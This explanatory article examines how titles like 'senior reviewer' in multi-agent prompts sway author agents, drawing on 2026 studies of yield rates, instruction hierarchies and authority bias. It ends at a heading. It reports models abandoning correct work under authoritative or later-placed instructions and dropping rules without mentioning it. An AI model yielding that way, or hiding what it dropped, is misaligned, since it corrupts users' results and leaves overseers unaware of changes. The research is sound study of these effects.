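# Role Labels and Reviewer Authority in Multi-Agent Prompts

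## Author agents, reviewer agents and the titles they are given

In current AI usage, an agent is a language model that a developer has set to work on a task, with its own instructions and often with tools such as a code editor or a search engine. Multi-agent systems put several agents on the same job. In one of the simplest arrangements, an author agent produces a piece of work, and a reviewer agent reads it and raises objections. Developers often give the reviewer a title, such as "senior reviewer", "expert verifier" or "judge", which adds only a word or two to the instructions. Reviewers make mistakes, so it matters whether the title alone can make the author agent give way, and whether it can outweigh what the reviewer wrote.

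### The review loop

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The author agent writes one that sorts the list and returns the element at position n // 2, where n is the length of the list and // divides and drops the remainder. The reviewer agent objects that the function returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, but the median is 2.5, because the median of an even-length list is the average of its two middle values. The author agent receives this objection next to its own draft and can either revise the function or refuse and explain why. The objection is correct, so it revises the function to average the two middle values when n is even.

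The reviewer also objects to the second draft, claiming that because Python counts positions from zero, the middle of an odd-length list is at n // 2 − 1. The objection is wrong, though it sounds plausible because off-by-one errors are common in programming. For the list 1, 2, 3, the expression n // 2 equals 1, and position 1 holds the number 2, which is the median. If the author agent accepts this objection, a correct function will start returning 1 instead. Nothing in the loop marks one objection as good and the other as bad, so the author agent has to judge them by their content. A title such as "senior reviewer" wouldn't help, because it would appear above both messages.

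Working systems arrange the author and reviewer roles in different ways. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026), the reviewer comes from a different provider than the coding agent and reads the coding agent's completed turns, and its verdict is advisory. CodeAgent, one of the agentic review systems surveyed in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), splits the reviewer's job among specialised agents that exchange messages under a supervisory agent. Sometimes the author is a human. CodeRabbit, the product studied in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), comments on pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase), and the developers decide how to respond.

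### What a role label is for

The agents in such a system may all run on the same underlying model, in which case they differ mostly in the text they are given. Before any conversation begins, the developer gives each agent a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions describing its task and how it should behave. A role label is the name or title that a prompt gives an agent. The label can appear in the agent's own system prompt, in the instructions of the agent that reads its messages, or above a message as the sender's name, and its placement affects which agents see it.

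Designers write role labels for two main reasons, one of which is to divide labour. *Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists the titles used in several well-known systems. ChatDev and MetaGPT, which build software, have a CTO, a programmer and a product manager, while AutoGen, a framework for conversations among agents, has a commander and a writer. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) formalises the idea as a mapping that assigns each agent a role, and each role has a set of permitted tasks. A role in this sense determines which agent writes the code and which one tests it.

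Designers also hope that roles will improve output, on the intuition that a model told to act as an expert will write more like one. The builders of the systems that Choi and colleagues list credit their roles with better performance. Choi and colleagues object that these builders did not consider how an authoritative title affects the other agents in the conversation.

The title "senior reviewer" combines a task with a rank. A system could divide its labour just as well without the word "senior", and the software need not give the agent any extra powers to match its rank.

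### Nominal authority and enacted power

Nominal authority is authority that consists only of a title. Enacted power is an agent's actual control over another agent's outcome, such as the right to block, rewrite or evaluate that agent's work. In a human office the two usually go together, so a title is a fair guide to who can do what. In an agent system they can easily differ, because the title is only text and the program that runs the agents determines their power. For example, a developer can give the title "chief architect" to an agent whose verdict has no effect on what the program does.

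In 1959, the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven sorted social power into five kinds, three of which Choi and colleagues use for their role labels. Legitimate power rests on a formal position that others accept (a judge, a foreman), referent power on respect and the wish to resemble someone (a mentor, a leader), and expert power on special knowledge (a specialist, an attorney). Choi and colleagues leave out reward and coercive power, which require the ability to give benefits or impose penalties, and a title alone doesn't provide that ability.

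*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) shows enacted power as a rule in a program. An upstream agent proposes one of seven options, and a reviewer returns a written audit with a recommendation. The program then applies one of two rules to the same audit, so the reviewer's authority changes while its text does not. Under "broad override", the recommendation becomes the final decision whenever the program can parse the audit. Under the "evidence gate", the recommendation replaces the proposal only if the audit correctly shows that the proposal breaks a binding constraint and that the replacement satisfies it. Otherwise, the proposal stands.

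Neither rule gives the upstream agent a say, so its work may change without it deferring to the reviewer. Experiments on power therefore need care, because the final output can change even when the author's behavior does not. Deference means moving one's answer toward another agent's position, which requires an author that keeps the decision. A reviewer with power can still put pressure on such an author, for instance when the reviewer will later grade its performance. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) kept a claim fixed and varied separately whether the agent making it had the title of vice president or engineer, and whether it had power over the agent judging the claim.

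### Two yield rates

In the median example, the author agent deferred to the reviewer once, and deferring a second time would have broken the function. The yield rate is the share of objections after which the author changes its work. It has to be calculated separately for valid objections, which point to real errors, and invalid ones, which object to correct work, because a single rate would treat the two cases alike.

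Invalid objections are an ordinary part of automated review. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) sorts developers' replies to comments from coding agents, and one category covers comments that flag a nonexistent problem or misread the code. In one case, an agent complained about the grammar of a message, and the developer answered that the message already used the singular correctly. In another, an agent warned that the build would break because somebody had removed required Java setup steps, but the developer said those steps had never existed. Some unwelcome comments are true but not worth acting on, and the rejected comments in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* include redundant and out-of-scope ones.

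Two more quantities follow from the yield rates. The label effect is the change in a yield rate when only the reviewer's title changes. The content effect is the difference between the yield rates for valid and invalid objections under the same title. The invented figures below show how these quantities relate.

| Title above the objection | Yield rate, valid objections | Yield rate, invalid objections | Content effect |
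|---|---|---|---|
| "Reviewer" | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| "Senior reviewer" | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Label effect | +10 points | +30 points | |

In this example, for every 100 valid and 100 invalid objections, the word "senior" leads the author agent to make ten more repairs and spoil thirty more pieces of correct work. The content effect shrinks by 20 points, the gap between the two label effects, so the author agent is worse at telling good objections from bad ones when the title is there. If valid and invalid objections were equally common, the overall yield rate would rise from 55% to 75%, and a developer who looked only at that number might conclude that the author agent had become more receptive to review. Whether the title is worth using depends on how often the reviewer is right.

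A title can be said to outweigh content when the author yields more often to an invalid objection from a "senior reviewer" than to a valid one from a plain "reviewer". In the table, the author yields to the first 60% of the time and to the second 80% of the time, so the title reduces the influence of content but does not outweigh it. Equivalently, the title outweighs content when its effect on invalid objections (30 points here) exceeds the effect of content under the plain title (50 points).

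In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) criticise a model's answer, let the model answer again, and record whether each answer was right. Their "paranoia rate" is the share of correct answers that the model abandons under criticism, and their "realignment rate" is the share of wrong answers that it corrects. These are close to the yield rates for invalid and valid objections, respectively. However, a model that moves from one wrong answer to another has yielded, but does not count towards realignment. The rates also depend on whether the original answer was right, whereas validity is a property of the objection, which can attack a wrong answer for a bad reason.

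All of this requires a task with a known right answer. Code helps because a program can test whether a function works. The review experiment in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) pairs each wrong implementation by a given model with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. It measures how well reviewers judge code rather than how often authors yield, but the same kind of pairing would also suit a test of authors. The two yield rates have no meaning on questions of taste. Choi and colleagues deliberately chose a task without a definitive answer, judging which of two texts is better, so that agents would not converge simply because one of them was right. Their experiment can therefore show agreement with a titled agent but can't show whether that agreement was a mistake.

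### Keeping the message fixed

The most obvious experiment runs the review loop once with "reviewer" in the reviewer's system prompt and once with "senior reviewer", then compares how often the author agent gives way. This comparison can't separate the effect of the title from the effect of the review text, because a model with "senior" in its instructions may write firmer, longer or better objections.

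In a fair test, the experimenter generates an objection once, stores it, and shows it to the author agent in separate fresh conversations, with the same draft and instructions and only the title changed. Model output can vary from run to run, so each version needs many repetitions. Any difference in yield rate beyond chance then comes from the title. Choi and colleagues did this with whole conversations in their second experiment. They took discussions between two agents both named "General Public", left the text unchanged, and gave the second speaker one of nine authoritative titles.

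Tone can still be mistaken for title. Chang and Geng keep the substance of a criticism constant and vary whether it opens collaboratively or sternly. A stern message from an untitled reviewer may well influence a model, but that effect comes from tone rather than a label. The choice of baseline can also mislead. "General Public" is itself a label, and a low-status one for a judge of writing, so a comparison with "Expert" may reflect less weight given to the layman as well as more weight given to the expert. A neutral name such as "Agent 2" would help separate the two effects.

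Freezing the message also limits the fair test, because the reviewer can no longer answer a refusal, drop a weak point or insist on it. The test therefore measures only the author's response to a single objection, not to a full review.

### Four situations in which researchers test authority

Experiments on authority among language models differ a good deal in what the model is doing when it sees the title, and most use one of four situations.

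In the simplest experiments, the title is attached to a hint. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) gives a model a multiple-choice question followed by one line in which a person of a certain rank "thinks the answer is" a particular option. For medical questions, the ranks run from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician. Each question appears in nine versions: one without an endorsement, four with each rank endorsing the correct option, and four with each rank endorsing a wrong one. The wording is uniform and the endorser gives no reasons, so comparing the ranks cleanly isolates the effect of the title. But the model has no earlier work of its own to defend and no argument to weigh against the rank.

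A titled debate partner is closer to a colleague. Choi et al. use ChatEval, a framework in which agents discuss which of two texts is better. "General Public" speaks first, an agent with a title such as "Judge" or "Specialist" replies, and they alternate for twelve turns. Choi et al. measure how often "General Public" makes the same choice that the titled agent made in its first turn. Here the partner gives reasons and the two agents respond to each other, but they are judging somebody else's text, and neither is assigned to review the other.

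In the third situation, the title belongs to a colleague who reports from an earlier step in a workflow. Huang and colleagues build a chain of five agents to produce a patient's treatment plan. One agent recommends the plan that clinical guidelines support. The next, a senior clinician whose prompt gives it strong biases, recommends an inferior plan. An auditor and a summariser then finish the task, and in one version of the experiment their instructions stress the clinician's experience. That cue is more than a title, and the last two agents are choosing between two colleagues' proposals rather than defending their own work. The experiment in *EAIR* also fits this situation, but with the roles reversed, because the titled agent is the one whose claim is under review. A reporter blames an outside vendor for an incident, and the agent that reads the claim has to investigate the evidence and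 publish a cause.

The fourth situation is the review loop itself, in which a reviewer objects to the author agent's work and the author decides whether to change it. Only this situation matches the question of whether a reviewer's title makes an author give way. The author can check an objection against its own draft and perhaps the reasoning behind it, but a request to respond to a review already suggests that a revision is due. The effect of titles may therefore be larger or smaller here than in hints or debates, and its size cannot be inferred from the other three situations. Of the experiments above, the one by Chang and Geng comes nearest. A model answers a question, an auditor without access to the correct answer criticises the reasoning, and the model answers again. However, the experiment varies whether the auditor is stern or collaborative, not the auditor's title.

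## Where a role label is written and which agent reads it

A language model reads only the text that a program sends it, so a role label can directly affect the author agent only if it appears in the text sent to that agent. On each of the author's turns, the program sends a request that usually contains the author's system prompt, the task, the draft and any messages the developer has chosen to pass on. The reviewer agent gets a separate request, so the two agents may read quite different descriptions of their roles.

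### Four places for a label

Suppose the developer of the median function wants to add a "senior reviewer". They have to decide where to write that phrase and which chat role to give the reviewer's message. A chat role is a marker, such as system, user or tool, that accompanies every message in a request and indicates what kind of source it came from. It is separate from the title "senior reviewer", but it can change how much weight a model gives the message.

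| Placement | Example | Who reads it | How it can reach the author's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's system prompt | "You are a senior reviewer." | Reviewer | Only by changing what the reviewer writes |
| Name tag on the message | "Senior reviewer:" above the objection | Author | Directly, together with the objection |
| Author's system prompt | "You answer to the senior reviewer." | Author | Directly, before any objection arrives |
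| Chat role | The program sends the objection as a system, user or tool message | Author | Directly, with no title involved |

If the title appears only in the reviewer's prompt, the author has no title to defer to and responds only to the text of the objection. However, the reviewer can reveal its title in the objection itself, for example by opening with "As the senior reviewer, I must insist". An experimenter who wants to keep the title from the author therefore has to search the objections for it.

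The program adds a name tag when it copies the reviewer's objection into the author's request, so the author sees the title even if the reviewer's own prompt never mentions it.

The sentence "You answer to the senior reviewer" in the author's prompt contains both a title and a reporting line, and either could raise the yield rate. To isolate the effect of the title, an experimenter would compare it with "You answer to the reviewer". The author also reads the sentence before writing anything, so the sentence may make the first draft more cautious and change which objections the reviewer raises.

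A label's placements often change together, because a developer may type an agent's name once and the program may insert it in several places. When Choi and colleagues changed only the role name in ChatEval's code, the new title could affect both the agent that carried it and that agent's partner. Their second experiment relabelled finished conversations, so the new label could not affect the agent that carried it.

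### Role prompts in published systems

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) simulates a software company and puts each agent's title in that agent's own system message. It splits the work into subtasks and assigns each to an instructor agent and an assistant agent. In code review, the pair is a reviewer and a programmer. The instructor gives directions, the assistant follows them, and they talk until they agree. Their system prompts are largely symmetrical and cover the subtask, the specialised roles, the tools and the rules of the conversation.

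*Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) reprints some of the role prompts. The Chief Executive Officer's prompt gives the agent its title, describes the other party as a colleague ("we are both working at ChatDev"), and continues, "I will give you one or more instructions, and you must help me". The agent with the company's highest title is thus told to take instructions. A programmer in ChatDev that accepts a reviewer's objection may therefore be following its assigned part in the conversation, whatever the reviewer's title. The objection remains visible during the phase, but only the finished solution passes to the next one, so a title in the dialogue can affect later work only through the code.

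*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) uses roles to route documents between agents. Each agent has a name, a profile, a goal and constraints, and works as a Product Manager, Architect, Project Manager, Engineer or QA Engineer. Agents publish structured documents to a shared pool and subscribe to the ones that suit their role, so the Architect mainly reads the Product Manager's requirements and pays less attention to the QA Engineer's output. Hong and colleagues wanted to avoid idle conversation, which they illustrate with greetings signed "Alice (Product Manager)" and "Bob (Architect)". Those signatures are name tags in the sense used above.

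The Engineer in MetaGPT also gets feedback from unit tests, which have no role label. Early versions missed errors during review because the models hallucinated, so Hong and colleagues made the Engineer write and run tests, read the results and try again, up to three times. This raised the pass rate on MBPP, a set of Python problems, by 5.4 points. Deference to a higher role can't change a test result, and a failed test is better evidence than an opinion.

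The other two well-known systems of that year, ChatEval and AutoGen, differ in how visibly they use titles. In ChatEval, the role name is a slot that can be filled with "General Public" or "Judge" without changing the instructions. AutoGen lets developers arrange the conversation freely, so they decide what information a Writer agent receives about a Commander agent.

Later systems put other agents' titles into an agent's own instructions more openly. In *ChatCollab* (2024), the product manager's instructions are to answer developers' questions by "coordinating with leadership, likely the CEO". The CEO's title thus affects the product manager even when the CEO has sent it no message. The developer's prompt mentions the product manager only in an instruction to wait for the requirements document, which sets the order of work, not rank. *CodeAgent* (2024) uses first-person role descriptions.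 One begins "I am a Code reviewer at CodeAgent" and lists defects, vulnerabilities and consistency issues to look for.

*BMW Agents* (Crawford, Duffy and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework from BMW's IT research centre that puts each agent's persona in its own system message. In one pattern, every agent's system prompt also describes all the others, and an agent hands over work by writing an @ sign and a colleague's name, so the name serves as an address. In a second pattern, one agent leads, and the others know only that the lead exists, report back to it, and may not end the task. The lead therefore has powers built into the system as well as a label, so an experiment on this pattern could not attribute the others' obedience to the label alone.

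Two reviewing arrangements in the same framework show why it matters which agent reads a role label. In the first, an Editor revises a document and a Critic checks whether the Editor has applied each rule. They alternate until the Critic reports that nothing is left to change. The Editor works from the Critic's comments, so a name tag on them could influence it. In the second, a separate Verifier judges the final result and returns only true or false, which the program uses to decide whether to plan the work again. Even if the Verifier's own prompt called it a "chief verifier", no working agent would read that title.

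*OrgAgent* (2026) keeps the company metaphor, with chief executive, technology, operations, solutions and compliance officers. Its Reviewer examines the draft and decides whether it needs revision, and another agent makes any changes. If the program enforces that decision, the Reviewer has power over the draft that the CEO's title doesn't provide.

In *Philosophical Dispositions as Behavioral Constraints for AI-Assisted Code Review* (Bansal, 2026), only the reviewer reads the role label. The baseline prompt begins "You are an expert code reviewer", and no author agent receives the output. The comparison can therefore show how a prompt changes what a reviewer finds, but not whether an author agent would defer to the reviewer.

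Frameworks change quickly, and a description of a role does not always show where the program prints it. One can find out for a particular system by logging the complete request that the author's model receives.

### Chat roles and the trained instruction hierarchy

A reviewer agent's answer is an assistant message in its own conversation. When the program copies that answer into the author agent's request, the answer needs a new chat role. A common choice is the user role, which also carries a human's requests. If the author agent calls the reviewer as a tool, the objection may come back in the tool role. BMW's framework returns even tool results as user messages, so the role need not match the real source.

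The choice matters because developers train some models to rank the roles. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) traces this instruction hierarchy to a 2024 proposal by Wallace and colleagues, in which system messages outrank user messages and user messages outrank tool outputs. OpenAI trained gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, to put a developer message between the system and user levels. The ranking applies when instructions conflict. If a system prompt forbids changing a function's name and a tool result asks for a new one, the model should keep the name. The ranking doesn't make system messages more accurate, so a failed test reported in a tool message is still a good reason to fix the code.

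Under this ranking, an objection from a "senior reviewer" in the tool role ranks below a plain request from the user. Benchmarks find that models often break the ranking. Laddha and colleagues also cite work by Geng and colleagues (2026) in which phrases such as "CEO requires", written inside a single user message, influenced models more than the system role did. A title in ordinary text can apparently compete with the chat role that is supposed to determine priority.

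### The "Position, Role or Label?" experiments

Most benchmarks of the hierarchy change more than the role label, because a system message also comes first and reads like a policy. Laddha and colleagues kept the wording of each instruction fixed and varied how it reached the model. They built 1,080 scenarios, each with up to five instructions that no reply can satisfy together. In one, a model writes a response for a web service, and different sources ask it to name the fields in camelCase, PascalCase, kebab-case and so on. Others concern which tool to call first, where to write a file, in what order to run three steps, and whether to carry out a restricted action. Code, not another model, checks which instruction the reply followed.

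The instructions come from five sources. An operator policy and a repository configuration share the system message (the developer message on gpt-oss). A user sends a plain message, a tool returns a result, and a saved memory note arrives as a user message. Every source except the user has a label line, such as "Operator policy for this deployment."

Seven experiments vary the delivery:

- Ladder sets two, three or five sources against each other in different orders.
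- Operator sends the same labelled policy in the real system message or in a user message, before or after a competing line.
- Boundary puts two conflicting lines in one message or in two.
- Context compares bare instructions with the same instructions inside realistic prompts, files and notes.
- Agreement has several sources ask for the same thing.
- Load changes the number of instructions and conflicts.
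- Tiers gives each instruction a priority number and states that the lower number wins.

Laddha and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models from three families and scored 1,887,356 replies. They ran the Qwen models both with and without a reasoning step. The ranges below cover different model sizes and reasoning settings, and most are percentages of replies that followed one of the competing instructions.

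| Measure | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later of two messages wins (user, tool, memory) | 69–89% | 60–81% | 51–58% |
| First line wins, both lines in one message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First line wins, same lines in separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Operator line, first in the system message, beats a later line | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63% and 76% |
| System message compared with the same labelled text as a user message, all tasks, both sent first | −38 to −5 points | −25 to −5 points | +1 to +4 points |
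| Same comparison, tool and file-writing tasks only | −49 to −6 points | −30 to −9 points | −14 to −11 points |
| Operator line gains when moved from first to last | +20 to +48 points | Not possible | +12 to +20 points |
| User line beats tool result, both orders | 53–73% | 60–79% | 69–77% |
| Declared priority numbers followed | 51–77% | 51–99% | 92–94% |

A policy at the top of the system message lost most of its conflicts with later lines in every model from both Qwen families, with and without reasoning. It did worse there than as labelled text in an ordinary user message. On gpt-oss, the developer message won most decided conflicts, which fits the way OpenAI trained those models. But gpt-oss often asked a question instead of acting. Across all usable replies, the operator line won 51% of the time on the larger gpt-oss model and 35% on the smaller one, about the same as the best Qwen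 3.5 result. The families also differ in message format and serving software, so the training may not explain the whole gap.

The penalty in tool and file-writing tasks may come from where chat formats place tool descriptions. These go in the system or developer turn, so a policy sent there sits beside them, while a labelled user message comes after them. The penalty did not appear in any model on format tasks, which offer no task tools. Position also affected gpt-oss. When the policy came last, gpt-oss followed it in about 88% of conflicts if it was in the developer message, and in 54–63% if the same labelled text was in a user message.

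Laddha and colleagues also tried to predict three-way and five-way conflicts from the two-way results. Including the position of the task line improved the predictions for every model. Including the source of each line as well as its position helped for both gpt-oss models and in 10 of 14 Qwen 3.5 configurations, but in only 3 of 10 configurations of the older Qwen 3.

The strong cases were weaker in realistic settings. Inside longer prompts and files, the operator's share fell by 15 to 30 points on gpt-oss, while on Qwen it rose in some cases and fell in others. The number of instructions had no consistent effect across model families. Reasoning helped all but the smallest Qwen models follow declared priorities, but even with only two priority levels, no model kept them in order in 95% of usable replies.

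### What carries over to a reviewer's objection

Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote the scenarios, and Laddha and colleagues reviewed them. The agents followed a guide under which no option could be the sensible answer on the task's merits. An objection to a draft normally comes with a reason that the author can check against its own code. Because the scenarios leave no such reason to give, the experiments resemble a reviewer that demands a change without arguing for it, and they can't show how often agents yield to valid objections compared with invalid ones.

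The experiments also leave open what effect a title has, because each source keeps the same label wording throughout. The Operator experiment changes only the chat role and keeps the label in both versions, so it doesn't show what a label adds to plain text. The closest test of that sets the user's unlabeled line against the labeled memory note. Both arrive as user messages, and they came out close to even in most models. However, a saved note has no rank, and a title such as "senior reviewer" might have a larger effect.

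The finding about position transfers better to reviews, because an objection always comes after the task and the draft. On Qwen 3, the advantage of a later line was 17 to 29 points smaller when both lines came before the task. Laddha and colleagues suggest that the model may treat a line after the task as a correction to it, and an objection is a correction. A Qwen author agent may therefore yield often simply because the objection came last. An experimenter who finds a high yield rate under "senior reviewer" needs to test the same objection in the same position under "reviewer" before attributing the rate to the word "senior".

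Two experimenters could test the same title and objection on the same model and report different yield rates because their programs divide the prompt into messages differently. One program might put the developer's rules and the objection in a single message, with the rules first, while another sends the objection separately. The Boundary results suggest that the first arrangement favours the rules and the second makes the objection more likely to prevail.

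Early system lines were weak on Qwen in experiments where lines competed. "You answer to the senior reviewer" in the author's system prompt supports the reviewer's objection, so it could still be effective. The experiments are more relevant to a rule such as "Do not change the function's name". If the reviewer then asks for a new name, a Qwen author may well drop the rule, whether or not the request carries a title.

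When a user's line conflicted with a tool result, every model favored the user's line on average. Part of that gap appeared even without a conflict, since models carried out a lone instruction up to 25 points more often when it came from the user than when a tool returned it. An author agent that calls its reviewer as a tool might therefore revise less often than it would for a reviewer in the user role, even if the tool reviewer has a grander title.

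Author agents may also give way to an objection without mentioning it. Laddha and colleagues applied keyword patterns to the answers and found that at most 3% of the decided replies to two-way conflicts flagged the conflict or hedged. An experimenter should compare the author's work before and after the objection, because the author may not report the instruction it dropped.

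## How a label on the sender changes a model's answer

Laddha and colleagues moved instructions around a prompt without changing the labels. In 2026, several other groups kept a recommendation the same and changed only the source the prompt credited it to. Most found large effects, though mostly on models that were answering a question and had no draft of their own.

### Endorsers of rising rank

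*Trust Me, I'm an Expert* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026), the January version of the paper later titled *Who Endorsed It?*, tested eleven open-weight models of 4 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from AQuA-RAT (algebra), LEXam (law exams) and two medical sets, MedMCQA and MedQA. In algebra, the endorser was a high-school student, an undergraduate, a graduate student or a professor. The ranks ran from an undergraduate law student to a senior legal counsel in law, and from a first-year student to a board-certified physician in medicine.

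Mammen and colleagues measured how an endorsement changed each model's accuracy and entropy, compared with its answers without one. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, so a fall in entropy means that the model has become more confident. The table shows the results for six of the models on MedQA when the endorsed answer is wrong. Each cell gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, followed by the change in entropy.

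| Model | Accuracy alone | First-year student | Third-year student | Chief resident | Board-certified physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 25.7% | +22.0; +0.380 | +14.1; +0.391 | +9.9; +0.362 | −17.4; −0.089 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 69.5% | −1.3; +0.019 | −3.0; +0.046 | −9.7; +0.046 | −37.9; −0.084 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Think | 27.7% | −7.4; +0.106 | −11.7; +0.078 | −18.1; +0.087 | −18.5; −0.379 |
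| Qwen-2.5-14B | 52.3% | +18.1; −0.344 | +15.2; −0.315 | +9.4; −0.335 | −6.3; −0.390 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 31.3% | +4.2; −0.418 | +3.7; −0.409 | +3.1; −0.395 | −4.5; −0.586 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.3% | +2.4; −0.018 | −0.6; +0.009 | −3.8; +0.026 | −22.5; −0.031 |

Accuracy fell with every step up in rank in all six models, and in five of them the largest drop came between the chief resident and the physician. The pattern was less regular on the algebra questions, where Olmo-3.1-32B-Think lost 12.2 points when the sender was labeled a high-school student, 11.0 for an undergraduate, 6.7 for a graduate student and 16.9 for a professor.

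Oddly, accuracy often rose when a junior person endorsed a wrong answer. Qwen-2.5-14B got 52.3% of the MedQA questions right alone and 70.4% when a first-year student endorsed a wrong option. Perhaps the model ruled out the option because a novice chose it, or perhaps the extra line changed how it worked through the question. Either way, the prompt without an endorsement is a poor baseline for the effect of a title, because the physician's prompt adds both an endorsement and a title. The student's prompt is a better baseline because it differs only in who endorses the answer. Against that baseline, the physician's title lowered accuracy by 24 points rather than 6 for Qwen-2.5-14B, and by 39 rather than 17 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

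The same correction applies to confidence. LLaMA-3.1-8B became much more confident when anyone endorsed a wrong answer, and a physician's endorsement raised its confidence only slightly further. Mammen and colleagues conclude that senior endorsers make models more confident in their errors. But they measured entropy over all of a model's outputs, including correct answers, so their figure can't show that confidence rose on the wrong answers in particular.

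Titles also helped when the endorsed answer was right. Phi-4-Reasoning's accuracy on MedQA rose from 69.5% to 98.1% when a physician endorsed the correct option, but was 68.8% when a first-year student did. LLaMA-3.1-8B reached 93.9% with the physician and 27.8% with the student. When the physician endorsed a wrong option, Phi-4-Reasoning still got 31.6% right and LLaMA-3.1-8B 26.8%, whereas a model that always copied the physician would score zero. Qwen3-4B-Thinking came much closer to copying, at 8.3%.

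Accuracy can also fail to show how much a title changes a model's answers. Without an endorsement, Phi-4 (the version without the extra reasoning training) got 29.2% of the MedMCQA questions right. When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, its accuracy rose by 10.7 points. Only 22% of its answers matched those it had given without an endorsement, compared with 79% when the endorser was a first-year student. The physician's endorsement changed most of the answers, but many of the original ones had been wrong.

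The eleven models had weak baselines on the algebra questions in AQuA-RAT. They scored between 18% and 36% without help, while guessing among the five options would score about 20%. Mammen and colleagues note that answers changed most in mathematics, although it is the most objective of their subjects. But a model that is close to guessing has little basis for keeping its own answer over a professor's. There was also no second run without an endorsement, so we don't know how many answers would have changed by chance.

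The endorsers gave no reasons, a limitation that Mammen and colleagues note, so their endorsements contained little information besides rank. These figures may therefore overstate how much a title adds to an objection that comes with reasons.

### Friends, human experts and other models

*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) compares kinds of source instead of ranks within a profession. Four models (DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Grok-3 Mini and Llama 3.3 70B) answered 300 yes/no items from each of three datasets: BoolQ (questions about a passage), StrategyQA (questions that need several steps of reasoning) and ETHICS (moral judgments).

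In the first experiment, the prompt ended with a report of what others had answered, such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO." The group consisted of one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models, and was always unanimous. Bajaj and Tiganj made the group right on a random half of the items, so its answer carried no information on average. They use the term "harmful conformity" for the share of wrong group answers that a model followed. This measure resembles the yield rate for invalid objections, except that the prompt contains no earlier answer from the model.

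A model answering without a group still gets some questions wrong, and on a yes/no question its wrong answer must match a mistaken group's. The models' error rates without a group are therefore the baseline for the results with groups of nine.

| Dataset | Error rate with no group | Follow nine wrong experts | Follow nine wrong language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 10–12% | 36.5% | 16.0% |
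| StrategyQA | 4–11% | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| ETHICS | 13–38% | 63.9% | 38.7% |

On BoolQ, nine mistaken senders labeled as language models raised the error rate by only a few points, while nine labeled as experts roughly tripled it. Friends had about the same influence as language models, with differences of at most two points. In a regression over all the trials, the odds of agreeing with experts were about 2.7 times the odds of agreeing with other models, and friends and models did not differ reliably. Larger groups had more influence. As in the medical questions, the expert label helped when the group was right and hurt when it was wrong.

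Bajaj and Tiganj also measured the probabilities that Llama 3.3 70B assigned to YES and NO. They report changes in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. On BoolQ, nine wrong answers labeled as coming from friends shifted the log-odds toward the wrong answer by 2.31. The shift was 3.70 when the label was language models and 7.97 when it was experts. A shift of 2.31 multiplies the odds by about ten, and one of 7.97 multiplies them by almost three thousand. Even the larger shift can leave the answer unchanged if the model starts out nearly certain.

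In the second experiment, one human and one language model always disagreed. Each item appeared twice, once with the human right and once with the language model right. Bajaj and Tiganj counted how often the tested model's answer differed from the one it gave with no outside opinion, and recorded which source it moved toward.

| Dataset | Answers that changed: expert against model | Answers that changed: friend against model | Changes toward the expert | Changes toward the friend |
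|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 7.12% | 4.08% | 91.2% | 39.8% |
| StrategyQA | 7.08% | 3.96% | 94.7% | 37.9% |
| ETHICS | 12.67% | 9.54% | 81.3% | 27.9% |

Models seldom changed their answers, but when they did, they nearly always moved toward the expert. These figures imply roughly how often a model yielded when contradicted. Because each item appeared with the sides swapped, the expert contradicted the model's original answer in half of the trials. In those trials, the model switched to the expert's answer about 13% of the time on BoolQ and StrategyQA and 21% of the time on ETHICS. It switched to a friend's answer 3 to 5% of the time in the same position. The expert label made a contradiction about four times as likely to succeed. The language model on the other side always supported the original answer, which probably helped to keep the rates low.

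Following the experts was not clearly a mistake. Experts are usually right more than half the time in their field, and a model that reads a single prompt can't learn that these experts are right only half the time. If it is 90% sure and nine independent experts contradict it, changing its answer may be sensible. But a "senior reviewer" in an agent system may run on the same model as the author agent, with one extra word in its instructions. If so, the title is no evidence of reliability, and the author agent has no good reason to trust the reviewer as it would a panel of human experts.

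Bajaj and Tiganj's experts were also human, and their other language models had no title, so the prompts never included an expert agent. The results for friends show that being human isn't enough to make the model defer. Expertise may matter whoever has it, or the model might trust a human expert but doubt a language model that claims the same expertise. A prompt that credited the answer to "nine language models specialised in this field" would help to distinguish these possibilities.

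Another worry is that the prompts resemble a famous experiment. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge the lengths of lines after a group had unanimously given a wrong answer, and many went along with the group. Bajaj and Tiganj cite that work, and their prompts use much the same arrangement, with nine people who all answer NO. Descriptions of Asch's study are common in the kind of text language models train on. A model that recognised the arrangement might imitate the conforming participants, or it might resist because the well-known lesson is that the group is wrong. Bajaj and Tiganj didn't test for this. An experimenter could hide the same manipulation in ordinary work, for example as nine approvals on a proposed code change, and check whether the effect stays the same size.

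### The authority-weighting formula and a clinical pipeline

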